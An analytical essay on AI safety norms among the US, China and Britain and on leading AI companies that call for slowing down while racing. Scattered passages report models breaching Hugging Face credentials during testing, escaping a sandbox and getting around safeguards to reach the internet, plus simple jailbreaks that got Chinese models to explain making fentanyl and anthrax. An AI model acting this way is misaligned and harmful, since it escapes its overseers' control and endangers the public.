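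The United States and China have jointly endorsed two safety norms. The first is that governments should tell each other about serious incidents. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the channel. But the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. Such a vague promise is almost impossible to break. The promise also depends on American companies reporting accidents to their own government, which the June order does not require.

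Kratsios soon wrote in a post that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The second norm, human involvement in military decisions, can be compared with the Pentagon's own strategy. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration now calls the Department of War, sent its leaders a memorandum headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three memoranda that together set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system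 to do what people intend. If Hegseth used the word in that sense, he was telling commanders to accept some risk that their systems would not do what they intended.

That is hard to reconcile with a call for human control, but it probably doesn't breach the agreement Bessent announced. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports two descriptions he gave of the agreement. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions", then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, a general could approve an operation and let software choose every target in it. The Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons is also open to interpretation, since it calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June, Trump ordered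 an update to the directive within 90 days.

The United States does more testing at home than it recommends abroad. Washington no longer presses other countries to test models before release, but a US government centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Other governments could still copy the practice, though with little encouragement from Washington.

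Bessent came closer to a double standard when he said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American models can be dangerous in the same way. In a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant mentioned that OpenAI researchers had recently breached data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while testing unreleased models. Different reactions may be fair, because a deliberate attack is worse than a reckless test, but if the danger lies in what the models can do, it doesn't depend on which country made them.

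### China's larger promises

China promotes many more norms than the United States. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, followed in 2024 by a plan to help poorer countries build AI capacity and in 2025 by an action plan on governance. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The organisation's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). At home, China has published three editions of an AI safety framework, in September 2024, 2025 and 2026.

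"Safety" has several meanings in these documents. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese officials have so far understood model safety mainly as regime security. They point to a state think tank's safety benchmark that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to compete harder for influence over AI rules, so they have reason to emphasise this meaning. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that Chinese AI law also uses risk categories found in international safety reports, such as misuse and malfunction, and that officials are tracking those risks.

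In late 2025, Chinese models appeared to fall far short of Chinese rules. Alex Colville of the China Media Project and his colleagues used simple tricks to get DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. One trick had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had long since blocked it. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Colville's tests were informal, and later Chinese models may be better protected.

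Colville's explanation is that China also promotes open access. Its companies publish models for anyone to download, which fits the government's promise to share AI with poorer countries and helps Chinese technology spread. But nobody can recall a model after publishing it, and users can remove its safeguards. Open access therefore conflicts with the safety norm China promotes, and the government has so far favored access. This falls short of its safety norm, although countries that receive free models may think China has kept its promise to share AI.

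Colville also found an official expert commentary on a recent edition of the framework, according to which the framework would "gain international trust" and help Chinese AI expand abroad. This is evidence about China's motives but provides little evidence about its compliance. Companies often adopt safety standards to sell more, and the standards can still work.

China's military programme is harder to judge. In a 2021 position paper for the UN weapons talks, China urged states, especially large ones, to develop military AI prudently and avoid an arms race. In 2022 Xi told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. An army can develop such systems quickly and still keep people in charge of them, so the speech does not prove a violation. But it fits poorly with the call to avoid an arms race, and China declined to endorse the last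 two summit texts on responsible military AI. Outsiders would need to see how Chinese forces test and control these systems to know whether China follows its own advice.

### Britain's compact before a British law

Burnham wants the G20 to sign the Manchester Compact at a summit in November 2027. His four guardrails would let people tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, make developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, let independent experts check developers' work, and keep AI from people who would misuse it. Britain has no general AI law that requires any of this. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.

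Burnham has not claimed that British law already contains the guardrails, so nothing here is a breach. It isn't a double standard either, because the compact would bind Britain like everyone else. Britain wants a common rule but hasn't adopted it alone. That was a reasonable position for the hockey player who went without a helmet but wanted a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

Waiting for the G20 to agree is less reasonable for these norms. Slowing down alone is expensive, but requiring developers to report accidents costs a country little. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British reporting law would cover at least one leading developer. The best argument for waiting is that companies may prefer one international standard to several national ones, and Parliament might have to rewrite an early law to match the compact. But if the G20 fails to agree, Britain could have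 spent a year or more asking for incident reports that it could have required.

A British law would also give other governments an example to copy. The European Union's AI law is the best-known example, but it looks less settled since the EU postponed the law's duties on high-risk systems by 16 months in 2026.

Britain has backed its appeal with money. The budget of its AI Security Institute is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives some $10 million a year, according to ABC News. The government has promised another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A government that only wanted to look responsible could have spent less. But the spending also serves British interests,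 as a recent cyberattack on the welfare department showed. Burnham said that the attackers used AI tools, and the department is in a part of the state that his cyber security bill does not yet cover.

### A charge of double standards

On 30 September 2026, four days after Xi returned from Washington, a Chinese state website published *中国AI威胁论* ("The theory of a Chinese AI threat"), which attacked the way some Western politicians, business leaders and journalists talk about Chinese AI. Xie Hui (谢, 2026), who wrote it, was an assistant researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the foreign ministry. The article responded to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that China's strengths in AI could endanger American security, and to a long Reuters report on Chinese efforts to prepare humanoid robots for war.

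Xie first disputes the evidence. A robot that can box or carry loads is far from a weapon an army can rely on, and Reuters itself found no sign that Chinese units had deployed armed humanoids.

The same Reuters report mentions that the US Army is exploring humanoid robots for reconnaissance and dangerous work. Anthropic works with American security agencies, and on 19 September Trump announced plans for an "AI force". Xie complains of a double standard in which people describe such American projects as innovation or defence but similar Chinese projects as a threat, and asks whether people judge danger by how a country uses the technology or by which country has it.

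Much of this deflects criticism. Xie writes a good deal about American military AI but almost nothing specific about the Chinese army's. To show that China takes the risks seriously, Xie cites the 2021 position paper, the three safety frameworks, and rules on generative AI and the labelling of AI content. The labelling rules don't restrain the army, and Xie leaves out China's refusal to endorse the summit texts on military AI.

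But Xie also argues that if military AI is dangerous, the same standard should apply to every country, which would include China, and governments should discuss human control, the risk of misjudgement, responsibility for mistakes and the limits set by international law. If military research on AI is normal, Xie says, nobody should condemn it only when China does it. The first position would strengthen a safety norm and the second would excuse both armies, but Xie doesn't choose between them.

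The charge is only partly fair. Saying that a rival's weapons threaten you is different from saying that nobody should have such weapons. Americans worry more about Chinese missiles than British ones because Britain is an ally, and that is not a double standard. Amodei's warning about China was a threat assessment of this kind. He has also argued for years that democracies should lead in AI because autocracies would use it for repression. People can reject that argument, but it does give a reason for treating the two countries differently. The charge would be much stronger against an American official who condemned the Chinese army for deploying AI without proper tests while Hegseth told American commanders that delay was the greater risk.

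### What the article might do to its readers

Chow and Levin's experiments on whataboutism suggest that Xie's examples are effective, because they are recent and concern the same technology as the accusation. The experiments also suggest that it matters little that the accuser is Chinese.

Chow and Levin, however, showed Americans the accusation. Xie wrote in Chinese for a Chinese website, where few American voters will see it. Xie's article probably has almost no direct effect on American support for chip controls, unless American politicians or journalists repeat the accusation.

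Xie's article is more likely to reach Chinese readers, and Gruffydd-Jones's work on news of American racism is a better guide to how they might react. That news hurt the image of the United States in China but slightly raised support for minority rights. Like many of the People's Daily's stories about racism, Xie's article followed American criticism. By analogy, it might lead some readers to think less of the United States and to wonder how the Chinese army controls its own AI.

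The effect is probably weaker here. Readers can picture the victims of discrimination, and many Chinese readers know of similar cases at home. Xie describes research programmes and a social media post, with no victims, and suggests that such research may be normal. A reader could easily conclude that everyone does such research and that China should too. The subject is also close to national defence, where loyalty may matter more to readers than consistency. Readers will most likely think less of the United States but barely change their support for limits on military AI.

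The demand for one standard may matter more later, because other governments can quote it if China refuses to discuss human control or responsibility for mistakes. A researcher's article doesn't bind the foreign ministry, but Chinese diplomats would find it awkward to call such questions unfair after someone at the ministry's own think tank has asked for them.

### What other countries have joined

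Many countries have signed up to what the United States or China offers, which suggests that inconsistency has not lost these governments much influence.

| Initiative | Led by | Signatories | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | China | 29 | Cooperation on AI and its governance |
| Pax Silica | United States | 24 | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
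| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership | United States | 35 | A shared pro-growth approach to AI |

Britain's compact has no signatories yet because governments have not agreed on a text.

These numbers are poor evidence that safety norms are spreading. Pax Silica is mainly about supply chains. The Chinese organisation has safety among its aims, but participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues called it more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. They also said that few African countries had joined, although *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, reports that ten African and twelve Asian countries were founding members. Other founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Signing was also a decision by governments, and public opinion in their countries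 may be quite different.

Geopolitical alignment partly explains which countries joined which group. No Western country joined the Chinese organisation, while Germany, Greece and the Netherlands were among the new members of Pax Silica in June. But Kazakhstan joined both within a month, which suggests that it wanted technology and investment from both sides and was not choosing the more sincere promoter of safety norms or the safer ally.

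Unequal access to technology helps explain governments' priorities. Participants sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

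China's offer suits these priorities better than the American one. Wong and Fedasiuk think China has gained ground in developing countries by talking about development and inclusion, and that its reputation will improve even if its diplomacy is mostly for show. Its free models probably help more than its speeches. Some firms now use Chinese models because American ones cost more or are harder to get, and others use both. China can benefit in these ways even if no one believes it develops AI carefully.

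Inconsistency still matters to these governments when it threatens their supplies. After Washington held back Fable 5, many members of Pax Silica, an American project to build secure supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. They doubted whether the United States would keep its promises to them, which affects their plans far more than whether the Pentagon tests its software properly.

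Distrust between Washington and Beijing limits what other countries can do about AI safety. The participants expected little from the UN General Assembly unless the two governments first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. A country that wants global safety rules may therefore fail to get them even if it trusts both governments.

### Whether rivals have to believe each other

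Some people think the race makes these appeals worthless. Xie sees warnings about Chinese AI as cover for restricting Chinese technology, and Bessent gave that suspicion some support when he said, in the interview announcing the agreement on military AI, that "proper chip restrictions" would be in place. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Colville is just as suspicious of Beijing and expects "China first, not safety first" whenever the two conflict. If each side regards the other's safety talk as a tactic, neither would have much reason to trust the other's promise to slow down.

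The opposite view is that rivals need only a shared interest to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when both were still building more nuclear weapons. Even if neither believed the other was sincere about peace, each needed a way to explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack, and that need grew with their arsenals. A government that detects an AI system breaking into its networks has a similar reason to want a quick answer from the country the system came from. Bessent made the general point when he said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

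Events since September mostly favour this second view on incidents. The two governments agreed on the channel despite their different views of the danger and their continuing disputes over technology. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi wanted it to develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions that the September meeting left open, and Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after Shenzhen.

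But the two governments have agreed only to measures that barely constrain them. A communication channel doesn't slow anyone's research, and a major military operation would normally involve a general. The Chinese account of Shenzhen contains Xi's general appeal for human control but no agreement on military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) likewise found no specific safety mechanism in the foreign ministry's account, and reported that Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

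Shared interests can therefore support a norm that rival states warn each other about incidents while they compete. They are much less likely to support a norm of slowing down, because each side would have to give up some of the lead it is racing for. Even the incident channel will become harder to use when a government has to report an embarrassing failure at one of its own leading companies. If it stays silent and the other side finds out, the next warning through the channel will be harder to believe.

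## AI companies that warn of danger and keep racing

The United States and China are each reluctant to slow AI development in case the other takes the lead, and the leading AI companies say the same about one another. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents, no better aligned than the one that had attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the entire internet. Anthropic still kept developing more capable models. Its defence, parts of which other companies share, is that someone will build the technology anyway, that a cautious company at the front does more good than one that stops, and that only a rule that binds everyone can slow the race.

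### "Someone will build it anyway"

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The small gaps between developers partly support him. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, a rival would probably match its best model soon.

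But this shows only that one company would achieve little by leaving. Each company can truthfully say that the others will carry on, and they carry on partly because they all reason this way. To show that stopping is infeasible for everyone, Amodei would need evidence that governments could not agree on a halt or could not check that others were keeping to it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. The plan is risky because an American lead of 6 to 12 months leaves little time for negotiations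 if China uses the pause to catch up.

A company that brings forward the date when AI reaches critical capabilities does harm even if others would have built the same technology later. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two before that date could greatly reduce the danger.

### The cautious company at the front

Amodei's case for staying in the race depends on other companies copying Anthropic, and he describes how this works in recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

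This evidence is first-hand, but it comes from a party with a stake in the matter, and it shows only that rivals were interested in the practice, not that they adopted it. Mowshowitz adds that applicants may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy has a cost. A leading company can pull others upwards with more force, but being ahead also accelerates the field. An invented example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without the cautious company. Its example persuades rivals to adopt safeguards that cut the chance by a fifth, to 8%. But it also speeds everyone up, leaving less time for safety work, and this raises the chance by a quarter, back to 10%. In general, if the example cuts the risk by a share a and the extra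 speed raises it by a share b, the company makes the world safer only if

(1 − a)(1 + b) < 1

Nobody has measured either number for Anthropic, and the company could also cause an accident of its own.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that its own practices are still far from good enough. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. So to justify being in front, Amodei has to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration of the race.

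The market forces he relies on may also reward some norms and punish others. Recruits may like a company that tests its models carefully, but customers want better models soon. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had unsettled some of their startup customers.

### "Only a rule for everyone can slow the race"

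Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic endorsed the July 2026 statement in which AI company staff asked for tools to slow development, and that it said its own research pointed to the need for them. Amodei says some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to.

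The premise is a persuasive reason to slow down, but critics doubt that the companies want the rule. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that companies and officials cite the race with China to avoid regulation. Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the government that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. The article's title refers to each country dropping its safeguards because the other might, which makes both less safe.

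Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument for deregulation and disputes each of them.

- Deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Regulation slows innovation. Abiri cites companies that say good rules helped them, and research on environmental law that finds generally small effects on competitiveness.
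- Winning the race makes a country safer. Abiri replies that models without safeguards help hostile states spread disinformation and help terrorists make biological weapons.

The first reply is less decisive than it looks. A lead of a few months used to matter little, but it may matter more if the leader can use its models to build better ones. The second reply works for rules on testing or reporting, but not for a limit on speed, because such a limit is meant to slow developers down.

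The charge that AI companies cite China merely to escape regulation fits some better than others. Amodei asks for a law that would let the government block the training of dangerous models, and he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further. A company trying only to escape regulation would be unlikely to do either. But Amodei does cite China as a reason to rule out a complete stop, the one measure that would end Anthropic's business of building ever more capable models.

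OpenAI has changed its position since 2025. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The Information reported in *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* that Altman had taken employees through three proposals for pacing, and it expected OpenAI to find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree on one. The companies' sincerity will be easier to judge when a legislature has a bill to vote on and their lobbyists have to take sides.

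### What sixteen companies did about their White House commitments

Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) checked whether all sixteen had kept them.

They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

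The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%.

Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the company scores they report fit 17%. Companies scored next lowest, at 34.4%, on the commitment to help outsiders report vulnerabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

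A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. The companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and several of the sixteen mostly use other companies' models, so they have few weights to guard. Some scores may be too generous. Meta earned the child protection point for working with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

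The race defence still does not easily explain the low score for security. A company can guard its weights without waiting for its rivals, and at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators, so some disclosure was possible.

Washington obtained new promises from AI companies on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wang and colleagues found that nobody had arranged to check the 2023 commitments, a fault the new audits could fix. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, some audits will be external, and the White House is considering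 whether to make the terms binding.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

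Google changed its rule in public and gave a reason, so it was contesting the norm rather than violating it. But the reason it gave was the AI race, even though it had kept this restraint alone for almost seven years and the pledge had not required anyone else to act.

Google's pledge had not spread far either. While it stood, OpenAI deleted a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies that November. Google acted consistently with its pledge for most of that time, so hypocrisy cannot explain why its rivals did not copy it. They had contracts to gain, and many of their leaders had come to see helping democratic armies as a duty.

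### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic publishes a document, which it calls a constitution, on how its Claude models should think and behave. The January 2026 edition applies to its general-access models, and Anthropic notes in it that some models it trains for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution. The constitution is therefore weak evidence of how a model built for an army or intelligence agency behaves.

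In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. Anthropic's usage policy also lets it relax some restrictions for selected government agencies, for example to allow them to analyse foreign intelligence. The company discloses this exemption, but it alone decides which agencies receive it.

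Anthropic's limits on how the Pentagon could use its models led to a public dispute in early 2026. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said today's AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those Ukraine uses, and did not object in principle to fully autonomous ones.

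The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while the case continued.

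Anthropic accepted a heavy loss to keep two limits, which is good evidence that it cared about them. The loss is much weaker evidence about the rest of its safety policy, because a company can sincerely oppose domestic surveillance and still race too fast.

The response of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, shows that companies can adopt the same norm in writing while its practical effect remains uncertain. Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, and within hours of Trump's order he announced OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but said that the contract reflected the same limits, which it would protect through existing law, technical safeguards and its own staff. After criticism, it added clearer wording on domestic surveillance. Outsiders cannot inspect the classified systems, so they cannot tell whether the two companies' limits would have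 the same effect.

### A six-week delay

The clearest test of Anthropic's call to slow down came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

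Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 adds in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) ("Claude has just announced a delay in training its new model, and ChatGPT is urging everyone to ease off too") that they include several senior team leaders, and that the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

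Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would buy.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
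| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks the first is slightly too low. The delay gains so little time because Anthropic's research continues. By January its researchers should have better methods, so the new model can recover some of the lost progress. The waiting period has a similar weakness because, as Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their estimates use the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so they do not independently confirm Lifland's.

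Even the 60-day wait Amodei wants in law would achieve too little by his own standard of an extra year or two. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14-day promise, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

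These estimates measure how much the delay reduces the danger, which is a poor guide to whether Anthropic is sincere. As in the earlier calculation of what a government can infer from restraint, how strongly the delay suggests sincerity depends on how much an insincere company would have been willing to lose. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are so close. A competitor that releases a better model six weeks earlier could win customers who do not return.

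Anthropic may have lost less than this suggests. It kept selling its existing models and continued its research. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). A share price can move for many reasons in one morning, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to be very expensive. Better security also protects Anthropic's own property. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have been ready to start in November.

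On the other hand, Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and a listed company that misleads investors about its plans risks being sued. Moving 100 technical staff off the work that produces better models is also a sacrifice, and hard to fake in front of colleagues. The delay is therefore modest evidence that Amodei means what he says about security and alignment, and weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a slowdown long enough to lose the lead.

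In the announcement, Anthropic also admitted that its security was inadequate for the next generation of models, more than three years after it promised the White House to protect its weights. The standard may simply have risen with the danger, since a more capable model is a more attractive target and could do more harm if stolen.

### Whether rivals have followed

Other companies have said they support slowing down. Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026) recounts that within a day of Amodei's first essay in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days before. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman accepted that a shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought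 it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

By early December, a few days after Anthropic's announcement, no rival was known to have delayed a model in response, though it was too soon to expect one to. OpenAI had already slowed down before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates a delay at OpenAI to September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

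OpenAI slowed down because of its own accident and didn't need Anthropic's example to do so. Anthropic was also reacting in part to OpenAI's trouble, since Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. So far, frightening incidents seem to have slowed these companies more than a rival's example has.

### How published safety frameworks spread

Anthropic has had more success with a less demanding norm, that developers should publish safety frameworks. It published the first in September 2023, and most leading developers now have one. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish such frameworks. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one, including Meta, Microsoft,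 Amazon, Nvidia and xAI.

The norm spread even though Anthropic was racing the whole time. Adopting it required little of companies, because each wrote its own danger thresholds. Governments also promoted it, first at the summit and then through legislation. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not they think Anthropic is sincere.

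Companies also copied ways of getting out of their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that a company that stopped alone would leave AI development to less careful ones. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic contested its old standard openly, but the original promise was the part of the framework that might have slowed the race. Anthropic made this change seven months before calling for a slower pace.

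Companies have often fallen short of their published frameworks. xAI missed its May 2025 deadline for a final version of its framework, released its Grok 4 model in July, and published the framework in August. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

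In China, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance with official backing. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and be more open about risks, much as Western companies had done. By the end of 2025, few Chinese companies had published their own safety framework with thresholds. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote the most detailed Chinese framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, drawing on Western examples.

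The Chinese signatories probably cared little whether Anthropic followed the safety norms it promoted. Their own government was asking for safety standards, and foreign customers might ask too. But signing did not guarantee that a company's safeguards worked. DeepSeek and Alibaba had both signed by the time Alex Colville and his colleagues got the two companies' models to explain how to make anthrax.

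## What can make an inconsistent promoter believable

A company gives up very little by signing a safety commitment, so its signature is weak evidence of what it will do. The same is true of speeches calling for AI safety by governments that are racing to develop AI. A costly signal, meaning one that insincere actors would have to give up too much to fake, could give other states a reason to believe the promoter is sincere.

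### Four ways to pay for a promise

Patell and Guest (*Demonstrating Restraint*, 2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use vastly superior AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival might otherwise attack first. Promoting a norm is a different task, because the audience includes friendly states and must take action rather than only refrain from attacking. But both tasks require others to believe a promise about future conduct.

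Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal.

| Kind | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Researchers' time spent on making models follow their written specifications |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Keeping researchers on that work year after year |
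| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips housed in another country, which could seize them if the state broke its word |

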